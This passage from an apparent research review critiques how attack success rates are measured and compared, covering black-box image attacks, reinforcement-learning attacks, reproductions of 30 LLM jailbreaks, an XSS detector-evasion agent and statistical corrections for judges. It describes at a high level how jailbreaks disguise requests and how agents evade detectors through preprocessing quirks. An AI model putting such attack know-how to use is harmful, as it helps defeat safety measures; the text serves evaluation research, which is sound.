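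RIBA had a tuning advantage on CIFAR-10. Krone and colleagues tuned its settings against the ResNet-18, then used the same classifier to compare it with Square Attack and SimBA, which ran with their suggested settings. Changing one setting is enough to reverse the result. With the usual entropy target instead of the tuned one, RIBA averaged 306 queries in the ablation, more than twice Square Attack's 147.

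Finding good settings is part of designing an attack, and Square Attack's suggested settings presumably come from tuning too, but nobody adjusted them for this ResNet-18. RIBA kept nearly all the same settings on ImageNet, and its results there were weaker. That would be expected if tuning explained part of its CIFAR-10 lead, although the larger images could also be responsible. Krone and colleagues don't say whether the images they used for tuning were separate from the 9,498 test images.

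A fair comparison would give every attack the same tuning budget on each target model. Queries are a better unit for this budget than configurations, because some configurations take many more queries to test than others. Researchers would tune each attack on images reserved for that purpose, fix its settings, and then run it on the test images. They would also publish the ranges they searched and the results with the suggested settings, so readers could see how much the tuning helped.

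Tuning a simple rival attack need not take much computation. Trying 20 configurations of Square Attack on 200 images each would take about 590,000 queries at its average of 147 per image, less than half of the 1.4 million used in its main CIFAR-10 test. Tuning a trained-policy attack takes much more computation because every configuration needs its own training runs. If researchers train each configuration once and keep the best, they will partly be selecting a lucky seed. They can correct for this by retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds and reporting only those runs.

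Researchers could also compare attacks on a target that none of the attacks has been tuned for. This tests whether an attack's settings carry over, and it is closer to what an attacker faces when they can't practise on the target model. A comparison of tuned attacks instead shows what each method can achieve with preparation.

### Eighteen images out of a hundred

Krone and colleagues also claim that RIBA can match a white-box attack, because RIBA and PGD each fooled their adversarially trained classifier on 18 of 100 images. A 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 12% to 27%, so the true rates could differ considerably.

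RIBA's lead over FGSM, a simpler white-box attack that fooled 13 of the images, is also uncertain. In the case most favourable to RIBA, it fooled the same 13 and five more. If two equally strong attacks differed on five images, all five would favour the same attack 6.25% of the time (2 × ½⁵), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

AutoAttack is a stronger baseline for attacks on this classifier, a WideResNet-82-8 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the classifier's accuracy as 93.11% on ordinary images and 71.59% under AutoAttack, with the same distortion budget of 8/255. AutoAttack therefore fools it on (93.11 − 71.59)/93.11, or about 23%, of the images it would otherwise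 label correctly.

PGD should come close to that. Bartoldson and colleagues say that accuracy under their 40-step version is usually only about one point higher than under AutoAttack, which would mean a success rate of around 22% here. Krone and colleagues gave PGD up to 10,000 steps but got 18%. Their 100 images may have been harder to attack than average, since sampling error alone is about 4 points. In that case, RIBA may be nearly as strong as AutoAttack. Alternatively, their PGD may have been poorly configured, and RIBA matched a weak baseline. Running AutoAttack on the same 100 images would help distinguish the two explanations.

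The choice of white-box attack can matter much more than this. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) used AutoAttack to retest published defences. One classifier's accuracy under attack was 26.9%, down from the 66.9% its developers had reported, while another's fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

A small sample can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In an example from Croce and colleagues, two of AutoAttack's four component attacks reduce a classifier's accuracy to 52% on 50 images. Its listed accuracy is 59.5% under all four attacks, which are stronger together. Those 50 images must have been easier to attack than average.

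Krone and colleagues had a practical reason to use so few images. The test needed about 840,000 queries and, with 160 network updates per query, around 134 million updates. Testing 1,000 images would have taken ten times as long. But if the success rate had stayed at 18%, the confidence interval would have been 15.7% to 20.5%, narrow enough to show that RIBA succeeded less often than AutoAttack, which had a 23% success rate.

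Even some of AutoAttack's successes are doubtful. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of images altered by AutoAttack no longer fit their original labels. Their best classifier mislabels about 26% of images under this attack, so up to 10 of every 26 apparent errors may be on images that people would also mislabel. On a highly robust classifier, an attack's higher success rate may come partly from changing what the image shows.

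### What random choice would achieve

Attacks that try to lower a game-playing agent's score by altering what it sees show how easily a missing baseline can mislead. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) tested such attacks on agents trained to play Pong, Space Invaders and a pole-balancing game. They built a model that predicted an agent's next actions from recorded play, used its gradients to compute the alterations, and compared the results with those of random Gaussian noise of the same l₂ size.

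The computed changes made the agent choose a different action more often than noise did, but they lowered its score only marginally more. One wrong action rarely loses a game, and the agent often has time to recover. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier attacks had the same weakness, and that researchers missed it because they had not used noise as a baseline. Attacks that use the agent's own gradients may beat noise by a wider margin, since Zhao and colleagues had to compute theirs from an imitation of the agent.

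For image attacks, a noise baseline is easy to run. RIBA begins with five random perturbations, so the share of images on which it succeeds within five queries is the success rate of those random perturbations. A full baseline would give random perturbations the same 10,000-query budget as the attack.

Noise is a suitable baseline for an attack that alters the whole input at once. When an agent chooses from a set of actions, a better baseline is a random policy with the same actions and budgets. Subtracting its success rate from the trained agent's gives the contribution of learning. McFadden and colleagues made this comparison in AutoRobust, the environment for editing malware reports, with 20 runs of each kind of policy. Trained policies could do better than the random policy, but the random policy was already strong. Giving the agent access to the detector's internal state did not reliably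 improve its results.

Domico and colleagues compare their agents with Square Attack and two other published attacks, but not with a random policy. A random policy under the same transition rule would show how much of the success comes from the rule alone. The success rate at the start of training is only a rough substitute, because a network with random weights may favour some actions over others.

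A trained attack needs to be compared with random choice from the same set of actions, even if it is also compared with a strong rival such as Square Attack. It might beat Square Attack because its designers gave it a better set of actions, even if the policy had learned almost nothing. This is a realistic concern, because the early malware agent barely outperformed random choice from the same actions. For language models, the corresponding baseline is to send the unmodified request as many times as the attack is allowed to try.

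## Do published success rates hold up when others run the attacks?

Researchers can check a published success rate in several ways. Rerunning the original code on the same target shows whether the code produces the reported rate. Rebuilding the attack from the paper also tests whether the paper describes it fully. Testing the attack on new inputs or a new target shows how well the result generalizes.

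The meaning of a low success rate depends on how the attack was retested. If the original code misses its published rate on the same target, the paper may contain an error or report a result from an unusually favorable random seed. If someone rebuilt the attack, it may do badly because they misread the paper. A low rate on a new target may not contradict the published rate. For example, Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of LGV, a transfer attack on image classifiers, falls from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained model from 2020, but the higher rate can still be right for ordinary classifiers.

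### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt by software agents

*Jailbreak Foundry*, the study that ran 30 jailbreaks on ten language models, first had to rebuild each attack. One agent read the attack's original paper and any code its authors had released, then wrote a plan. A second agent wrote the program, and a third compared it with the plan and sent it back if anything was missing or different. Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack with the original paper's dataset and target model and, where feasible, its judge.

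The reproduced rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. The average gap in either direction was 5.7 points. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate for the ISA attack to 20 points above it for SATA-MLM.

These are rebuilds, even where the authors had released code, because the agents read that code without running it. Separately, Fang and colleagues ran the original programs for two attacks, Past-Tense and QueryAttack. They tested Past-Tense on three requests, and the original and the rebuild both succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after 20 attempts. For QueryAttack, they checked only that the prompts had the same form, and did not compare outcomes.

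### Testing the average

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average gap near zero. Of the 30 reproduced rates, 18 are within five points of the published rate, six are between five and ten points away, and six are further away than that. The gaps have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which is more useful than the average gap of 0.26 points for judging whether a particular rate holds up.

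A reproduction that misses the published rate by 20 points has failed, whether its rate is too high or too low. Fang and colleagues attribute their higher rate for SATA-MLM partly to stronger retries, which means their program is a better attack than the published one.

They also treated low and high results differently. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and revised the program, and the system kept the revision unless it scored lower. Attacks that came out more than 10 points too high got no such review. Six attacks went through this process, which reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. This raised the average across all 30 attacks by 1.7 points, so without it the average difference from the published rates would have been about −1.5 points. (The final rates in the results table imply a slightly larger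 improvement, which would make it −1.8.) Some of the improvement may be luck, because keeping the better of two noisy results raises the rate even when the revision does nothing.

The average also combines two different groups. The 22 attacks with usable code from their authors averaged 2.0 points above the published rates, and the eight without it averaged 4.5 points below. Three of those eight had originally relied on human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o. Either the attack or the new judge could have caused their gaps of −6.0, −4.2 and +2.0 points. But the change of judge doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the other five attacks averaged 5.5 points below their published rates.

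Success rates may also depend on which requests are counted. Under the coding agent's instructions, a request is left out of the success rate if a call to a language model still fails after several retries. If an attack succeeded on 40 of 50 requests and five of the other ten were left out for this reason, its rate would be 89% instead of 80%.

Three rows of the results table contain arithmetic errors:

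| Attack | Published rate | Reproduced rate | Difference listed | Difference by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| RTS-Attack | 96.2% | 92.0% | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| TrojFill | 97.0% | 87.5% | −6.3 | −9.5 |

The effect on the averages is small. The reported +0.26 matches the differences obtained by subtraction, but the reported 5.7 matches the listed differences and should be 5.9. The text also says that 16 attacks scored above their published rates, but the table shows 14 that did and two that matched them exactly.

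Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, which are both public. The study doesn't cover papers that used their own unpublished requests, which would be harder to reproduce. Within its scope, it is fairly good evidence that most published rates for prompt-based jailbreaks are roughly right under the settings each paper used. It doesn't show that any single rate is accurate to within a few percentage points.

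### What the authors' code adds

For five attacks with released code, Fang and colleagues also had the agents work from the paper alone. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers.

| Attack | Published rate | Points gained by having the code |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100% | 48.6 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 34.8 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 10.1 |
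| EquaCode | 87.1% | 5.3 |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 5.2 |

Most of the benefit of having the code comes from GTA and SATA-MLM. EquaCode is close to a fill-in template, and its paper contains nearly everything needed to rebuild it. GTA holds a conversation over several turns, and its rebuilt program is almost 12 times as long as EquaCode's. Fang and colleagues found that the code mainly supplied small decisions the papers had left out, such as default settings, longer descriptions of the role the target should play, and strict output formats. These decisions accounted for about half of GTA's success rate. A published rate therefore applies to a particular program, and another program built from the same idea may succeed much less often.

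Fang and colleagues chose the five attacks partly because they included the largest gains over published rates. An average above the papers' 77.0% was therefore almost guaranteed, and the 86.3% does not show that rebuilding improves attacks. The same choice probably exaggerates the benefit of the code somewhat, because an attack that did unusually well with the code is likely to do less well in any other run.

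The measured success rate also depends on which model plans the reimplementation. When Fang and colleagues switched the planning model to Kimi-K2.5, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, even with the original code available. With no plan, it was 94%. Someone who had used only Kimi-K2.5 as the planner could have reported that GTA failed to replicate, even though the plan was at fault.

### The one attack that learns from rewards

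Qi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *MAJIC*, describe the only one of the 30 that comes close to reinforcement learning. Their attack has a pool of ways to disguise a request and a table M, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is the probability of trying disguise j after disguise i has failed. They fill in the table beforehand by testing pairs of disguises on a small open-weight model. During the attack, the result of each attempt updates an entry:

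Mᵢⱼ ← Mᵢⱼ + α · [ r + γ · maxₖ Mⱼₖ − Mᵢⱼ ],

where r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor. The formula comes from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much return each action will bring in each state. Here the state is the disguise that just failed, and the action is the next one to try.

Learning raised the attack's success rate in the original experiments. On GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded on 95.7% of one set of requests, compared with 76.5% when the table stayed fixed and 65.2% when disguises were chosen at random. On AdvBench, the published rate was 94.5%, while Fang and colleagues, who had no code to work from, got 86.0%.

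That result is hard to interpret. Of the 30 reproduced rates, 17 are multiples of 2%, which suggests many tests used 50 requests. With 50 requests, the 95% interval around 86% runs from about 74% to 93%, so chance could explain most of the gap. The learning may also have worked less well in the rebuilt version. Qi and colleagues leave the details of r, α and γ to an appendix, and their formula doesn't say how to turn a row back into probabilities after changing one entry means it no longer adds up to 1, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to choose a method. An overall success rate can't show whether the updates contributed as much as they did in the original.

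Going by Fang and colleagues' descriptions, none of the 30 attacks trains a neural-network policy. They send prepared prompts, try random variations, or revise their prompts using stored rules or a language model. The small average gap in *Jailbreak Foundry* is therefore almost no evidence about attacks that do train one.

### A trained attack that replicated for an unexpected reason

The most thorough independent check of a trained-policy attack comes from web security. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver malicious code to its visitors' browsers. In *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues rebuilt a 2022 attack by Chen and colleagues on neural networks that detect such code. The state records the agent's past actions, and each action changes the malicious input in one of 27 ways. The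 reward is 10 for evading the detector and −1 for being caught.

Pasini and colleagues could not get the original code, data or detectors, and the original authors never answered their request. They used a different dataset and replaced soft actor-critic with PPO, because their software library supported soft actor-critic only for continuous actions. They also left out two commercial detectors they couldn't obtain, then trained ten agents against each of three detectors.

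| Detector | Original evasion rate | Rebuilt evasion rate | Evading inputs that still worked as attacks | Still an attack after the detector's preprocessing | Evasion rate after retraining with a validity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.0% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 2.7% | 98.1% |
| MLP | 99.7% | 99.7% | 92.9% | 2.2% | 97.4% |
| CNN | 99.2% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 7.4% | 96.9% |

The rebuilt rates were close to the original ones despite all the substitutions, and on their own would have suggested a successful replication. Pasini and colleagues also examined how the agents succeeded. Before classifying an input, the detector splits it into tokens and replaces all but the most common ones with a placeholder. The agents had learned to produce unfamiliar tokens, so placeholders made up 44% to 47% of what the classifier received, compared with about 6% for unmodified inputs. After this replacement,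 the malicious structure had usually disappeared.

Pasini and colleagues consider this a serious threat to the validity of the original results. The evasions are still real in one sense, because a browser would receive the input before this preprocessing. Multiplying each evasion rate by the share of inputs that still worked gives about 92% for all three detectors. But a defender could stop the attack by rejecting inputs with too many unknown tokens. Any method that produced such tokens would also have succeeded, so the near-perfect rates reflect the detectors' preprocessing more than what the agents had learned.

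They then retrained the agents with a reward of −2 whenever the preprocessed input was no longer an attack. The evasion rates stayed between 96.9% and 98.1%, and almost all of the evading inputs remained valid after preprocessing. The original claim therefore held up under a stricter test than the first one. The validity check can make mistakes, because it is a program that compares a test page's structure with and without the input. None of the experiments compared the agents with random choice from the same 27 changes, so it is still unknown how much the policy contributes.

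### Little other evidence on trained attacks

For malware, the clearest independent test is still Song and colleagues' rerun of the 2018 evasion tool, in which learning added almost nothing.

McFadden and colleagues retrained Link and SQIRL, two published agents that search websites for security holes, 20 times for each setting. SQIRL found 88.5% of the holes in test sites that did not filter their inputs but only 41.1% in sites that did. These agents attack ordinary software, not machine-learning models. The experiments show that outsiders can retrain such agents when the code is available, but they compare results across training and test conditions, not with the published rates.

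*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested a simple random-search attacker against language models that operate a web browser, and the attacker never succeeded. The paper presents this 0% as a lower limit for attackers that use reinforcement learning. The result is not evidence against the published results of RL-Hammer, an attack that trains a language model with GRPO, because the test allowed only about five queries per case and did not use RL-Hammer's training method. One explanation the paper considers is that its hand-written attack texts resemble those that models have learned to refuse, while trained attackers find different wording.

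Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of RIBA, Max Loss or Min Norm, the image attacks by Krone and colleagues and Domico and colleagues. None of the attacks that Djilani and colleagues describe in their large comparison uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The reported success rates for trained image attacks therefore come almost entirely from the groups that designed them.

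### What a rerun of a trained attack needs

A prompt-based jailbreak can be very easy to copy. DeepInception, for example, places requests inside a story. The rebuilt version has 18 lines of core code, uses the original prompts almost word for word, and had a success rate of 42.0%, compared with 41.6% in the paper. A trained policy is harder to copy because it consists of network weights, which papers don't print. Others need either the saved weights or everything required to produce similar ones.

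Running a saved policy on the original test inputs checks whether its success rate was measured correctly. To check whether the method reliably produces policies that good, others need to train new policies with new seeds. An attack could pass the first check and fail the second if the published result came from a lucky run.

Anyone retraining an agent needs the reward code more than the formula in the paper. The two published rewards for Min Norm would produce different agents, and the 2023 formula for RLAB, read literally, rewards the agent for failing. Even a correct description in words can be too vague. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a reward for detecting attacks combined with a penalty for false alarms, which can lead to very different behaviour depending on the sizes of the reward and the penalty.

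Results also depend on the training inputs, including their exact format. The 2022 paper on cross-site scripting didn't specify whether an input was a whole web request or only part of one. When Pasini and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and gave it attacks from another, preprocessing destroyed more than 60% of the attacks before any agent had changed them, so an evasion rate measured on those inputs would have been high whatever the agent did.

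Rerunning an attack also requires the rollout length, the number of updates and the other training settings. Without the rollout length, even the number of queries used to train Max Loss is uncertain by a factor of several hundred. In a network-defence task, McFadden and colleagues changed one PPO setting at a time and trained 20 agents for each version. Some changes greatly altered the final score, and two versions were still improving when training ended after 2.5 million steps. Someone who guessed a missing setting could easily stop training too early and conclude that the method was weak.

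Few papers supply everything needed to reproduce their results. Of the 66 security papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, at most 21 both fully specified the decision process and reported every training setting. Anyone reproducing that work would still need the training data and target models.

### Targets that change after publication

Even complete code and data are not enough to reproduce a published success rate if the target model has changed. Many language models run on their developers' servers, and the developers can update or withdraw them at any time.

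*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a large drop in the success rate of GCG, which searches for text to append to a request. GCG had succeeded on 44% to 50% of requests to GPT-3.5, depending on the source of the requests. After the attack texts were released, its rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. By comparison, randomness in some of the other models changed success rates by at most 1 to 3 points. Someone who tested the same texts later would have got a far lower rate, even though nothing was wrong with the original measurement.

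Publishing an attack's exact texts lets others check it, but also lets the developer block them. If a later test finds a low success rate, readers can't tell from the rate whether the attack has been blocked or never worked as well as its authors claimed. If the authors saved the original responses, others can at least check how the judge scored them.

Using a fixed seed doesn't guarantee that a rerun will produce the same success rate. The attacker in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* makes the same choices every time it runs with the same seed, and a complete rerun costs about $10. But the seed doesn't control the hosted models, which may respond differently next time.

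Other parts of an experiment can disappear or change too. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt ABJ, the provider of the original helper model was no longer available, so they used GPT-4o mini instead. Many judges are also hosted models, and updating a judge can change the success rate even if the target and the attack stay the same.

Model updates especially affect trained-policy attacks because training can take thousands or millions of queries. If the developer updates the model during training, the agent learns from the rewards of two different targets. If the update comes after training, a test of the saved policy measures how well it transfers to the new version, and no one can repeat the original experiment. Anyone can keep an unchanged copy of an open-weight model, so others can check a trained attack on one as long as the attack's files survive.

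## What evaluation practice would make success rates comparable?

Researchers can't fix most of the problems in these comparisons after the experiment, so whether a success rate is comparable with others depends largely on decisions made before the first test query. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their critique because the saved data from earlier ones was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

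### The steps in order

1. State the claim and the estimand that would support it, because a rate for one saved agent and a rate for a training method are different quantities.
2. Fix the attacker's access, the distortion budget and the validity conditions, since looser rules raise the rate without improving the attack. The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues adds the quantity and quality of the data the attacker starts with.
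3. Choose the target models and test inputs before running any attack, so that nobody can pick the combination on which their own attack happens to win.
4. Give every method the same tuning budget and query budget, because a change of settings can reverse a ranking. McFadden and colleagues also recommend giving the methods the same information and capabilities.
5. Report training queries separately from test queries, so that readers can spread them over as many successes as their own attacker would need.
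6. Run a random policy with the same actions or, for language models, send the unmodified request as many times as the attack may try, because these baselines show what the learning or the jailbreak adds.
7. Score the results with a judge that did not supply the reward, since training favours whatever the rewarding judge wrongly accepts.
8. Repeat the whole training run with new seeds, because testing on more inputs can't correct for a lucky agent.
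9. Publish the result of every run on every input, because nobody can calculate a paired test from two percentages.

Not all of this applies to every attack. Image attacks need no separate judge, and per-input attacks such as RIBA have no training queries to report separately.

### Two attacks on the same inputs

Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 620 of 1,000 images and attack B on 580. If these were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 8.3 percentage points, so chance could explain A's lead. But both attacks were run on the same images, and many of those are easy for both or hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds.

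| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 550 | 70 |
| A fails | 30 | 350 |

Let b be the number of images that only A fools and c the number that only B fools. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 40²/100 = 16, which is strong evidence that A succeeds more often. The 95% interval for the difference is

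(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or about 2.1 to 5.9 points. If the attacks disagree on fewer than about 25 inputs, the exact binomial probability of such an uneven split is more reliable.

The same two success rates could come from attacks whose outcomes differ on many more images. If only A succeeded on 240 images and only B succeeded on 200, the rates could still be 62% and 58%, but χ² would be only 3.6. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a table that reports only the two percentages. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the outcome of each request so that others can make paired comparisons.

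How often the attacks disagree also determines how many inputs the test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 · d / Δ²

inputs, where d is the share on which the attacks disagree. Detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 490 inputs if d is 10%, and about 2,200 if it is 44%. A small trial on the tuning inputs can give an estimate of d.

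### Allowing for different training runs

McNemar's test compares two fixed lists of results, so it can't account for an agent that did well because of a lucky training seed. To support a claim about the training method, researchers have to train several agents with different seeds and test each one on all the inputs.

They can then calculate, for each input, the share of A's agents that succeed minus the share of B's runs that succeed. The average of these differences is the gap between the two success rates, and its standard error is approximately

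√( s_A²/m_A + s_B²/m_B + s_d²/n ).

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each attack's success rate across runs, m_A and m_B are the numbers of runs, and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences across the n inputs.

A two-level bootstrap gives an interval by resampling the runs and the inputs:

1. Draw m_A of A's agents at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Do the same with B's runs.
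2. Draw n inputs with replacement, and use the same draw for both attacks.
3. Calculate the difference between the success rates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses a similar procedure to compare language models, resampling the test items in pairs and the human-labelled data separately. With only three or five agents, a bootstrap interval is too narrow, and a t-interval based on the standard error is safer.

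Neither method resamples the target models, so an interval from an experiment on two targets applies only to those two, however many agents and inputs the researchers used.

### An invented comparison from start to finish

Suppose researchers claim that training a policy produces a stronger attack on image classifiers than random search does. (All the results in this example are invented.) The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two attacks' success rates within 1,000 queries per image, averaged over new images and new training runs. Both attacks see the classifier's scores and have the same l₂ budget.

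The researchers choose two targets in advance, an ordinary classifier and one with adversarial training. They choose 1,000 test images that both classifiers label correctly, and set other images aside for training and tuning. Each method gets 10 million tuning queries per target, which is enough to train agents with about five settings, or to try random search with at least 20 settings on 500 images each. The researchers then fix the settings, train ten new agents for each target, and run random search ten times.

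| Reported result | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents, average success | 70% | 35% |
| Trained agents, lowest to highest | 63% to 76% | 26% to 43% |
| Random search, average success | 62% | 33% |
| Random policy with the agents' actions | 58% | 34% |
| Trained agents minus random search, with 95% interval | 8 points (4 to 12) | 2 points (−2 to 6) |
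| Queries per success, trained agents | 579 | 2,157 |
| Queries per success, random search | 823 | 2,270 |
| Training queries per agent | 2 million | 2 million |

The queries per success include queries spent on failed attacks. For the ordinary classifier, the standard deviation between agents is 4 points, which contributes 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, to the standard error. The standard deviation of the differences between images is 40 points, which contributes 40/√1,000, also about 1.3. Random search varies by only 0.8 points between runs and adds almost nothing. The combined standard error is 1.8 points, which gives the interval from 4 to 12.

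These results support the claim for the ordinary classifier. The trained agents beat a random policy with the same actions by 12 points, so learning contributed to their lead. They need 244 fewer queries per success than random search, so an attacker would need about 8,200 successes to make up for the 2 million training queries. An attacker with a few hundred images to disguise would do better with random search, despite its lower success rate.

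The results don't establish an advantage against the adversarially trained classifier, but a lead of 6 points is still possible, so they don't show that the attacks are equally strong. The researchers can therefore claim a higher success rate only against the other classifier, under these budgets. The results also don't show that adversarial training removes the advantage of learning, because the two classifiers may differ in other ways.

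A more typical paper might have reported only the best agent for each target, with leads of 14 and 10 points over random search that a paired test would seem to confirm. Suppose the best agent fooled the adversarially trained classifier on 160 images where one run of random search failed, and random search succeeded on 60 where the agent failed. Then χ² would be 45. The result would hold for that agent, but the worst of the ten agents trails random search by 7 points.

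### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

The invented comparison needed no correction for misjudged successes because a program checked the labels. For language models, the judge's errors change the expected success rate to TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the real success rate. Rearranging this gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and it was first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The two error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

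Suppose the judge accepts 30% of 500 responses. In a calibration set of 100 real successes and 100 real failures, it accepts 90 of the successes and 10 of the failures. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 25%.

The calibration set is itself a sample, so the correction adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

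where n is the number of test responses and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 33%. Without the correction it would have run from 26% to 34%, which is narrower but centred on the wrong value.

Most responses in the example are failures, so uncertainty about the FPR contributes nine times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the TPR. Labelling more failures than successes would therefore narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then using its results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

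The correction becomes unreliable when the judge's TPR and FPR are close together, because it magnifies small differences in the reported success rate. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR is 45%, a reported rate of 48% is corrected to 30%, while one of 45% is corrected to zero. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the formula divides by zero, so *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case. Such a judge accepts successes and failures equally often, so no formula can recover the real rate from its verdicts.

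Even a good judge can make a success rate unreliable if researchers have measured its error rates imprecisely. Suppose a judge accepts 8% of the responses from a well-defended target, and in validation it accepted three of the only 50 responses that people had labelled as failures. The estimated FPR is 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 16%. With a TPR of 90%, the corrected success rate is 2.4% if the FPR is 6%, and 6.8% if it is 2%. If the FPR is 16%, the formula gives a negative rate. Given these data, the target might be moderately vulnerable or might never have complied.

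The judge's error rates should be measured separately for each model, because applying one model's rates to another can make the comparison worse. In the earlier example, two equally vulnerable systems had reported success rates of 46% and 60%. Correcting each with its own error rates gives 50% for both. Correcting both with the first system's error rates leaves the first at 50% but raises the second to 73%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

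Fiedler found a more serious failure in a test on exam questions, where a comparison with shared error rates confidently favoured the less accurate of two models. One judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 on one model's biology answers but 0.09 on the other's, barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends checking that TPR minus FPR is similar for both models before sharing a calibration set, but warns that passing this check isn't sufficient. The two systems in the earlier example would pass, because the value is 0.60 for each.

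For a trained attack, the labelled responses should come from the final agents. With best-of-K scoring, people need to label the outcomes of complete sets of K attempts.

Fiedler also tested PPI++, another correction, which starts from the human labels:

α = H + λ · (ASR − L).

H is the share of labelled responses that people call successes, L is the share of the same responses that the judge accepts, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the simulations, PPI++ remained reliable with judges too weak for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. PPI++ generally needs a separate labelled sample for every model in the comparison, which makes it more expensive.

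### What existing proposals settle

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, make sure the estimands are comparable, check that the test requests ask for undesirable behaviour, and report the judge's performance separately for each target and jailbreak. Where the judge's error rates differ a lot, they also recommend correcting for them. This is the most complete account of what makes two rates comparable in principle. It focuses mainly on systematic error, so it does not cover how many runs to make or how to divide a tuning budget.

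Nguyen and colleagues focus on what researchers should record, including the model version, random seeds, stopping rules, failed calls and retries, every prompt and response in order, and whether the people labelling responses knew which attack had produced them. With this record, someone else could recalculate a success rate under different rules. They also ask for repeated complete runs, and note that 100 responses within one run don't count as 100 runs. They don't specify which statistical test to use or how many repetitions are enough.

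Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, address attacks with many possible settings, for which papers often report only the best result. They propose publishing the success rate for every configuration tested, along with two summary figures. The first is the Variant Sensitivity Measure,

VSM = (best rate − average rate) / best rate,

which is zero if all configurations do equally well. The second, Union Coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds. They tested nine configurations of PAIR, a jailbreak that revises its prompts, on the small open-weight model Mistral-7B. The best rate was 69% and the average 39.7%, for a VSM of 0.425. The three prompt templates together succeeded on 88% of the requests.

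These figures can change which of two attacks looks better. In an example from Maple and colleagues, one attack has a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and the other has a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. Their average rates are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the lower best rate is better for someone who can't tune it.

The VSM depends heavily on which configurations researchers include. For a jailbreak that teaches the model a letter-substitution code, Maple and colleagues report a VSM of 0.80 on Mistral-7B over 36 configurations. The six most successful configurations all use the same coding level. Counting only those six reduces the VSM to 0.19, while the highest success rate stays at 81%. The paper defines that coding level as leaving all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't encoded. A baseline of unmodified requests would show how much of the 81% comes from the jailbreak, but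 the paper doesn't include one.

Union Coverage is a form of best-of-K scoring in which each attempt uses a different configuration. The three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. Maple and colleagues take the gap between 69% and 88% as evidence that different templates work on different requests. But if the templates' successes were independent, at least one would have succeeded on 93% of requests, so some of the gap may come from having three attempts. Running the best template three times would show how much.

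Shared benchmarks settle some of these choices for everyone. RobustBench, which ranks defences, fixes the distortion budget and the set of attacks. Its public classifiers are also convenient targets for comparing attacks. For language models, HarmBench supplies 400 harmful requests and a standard judge. Fang and colleagues describe JailbreakBench as putting more emphasis on runnable attack files and fixed test settings, so that researchers can track attacks and defences over time.

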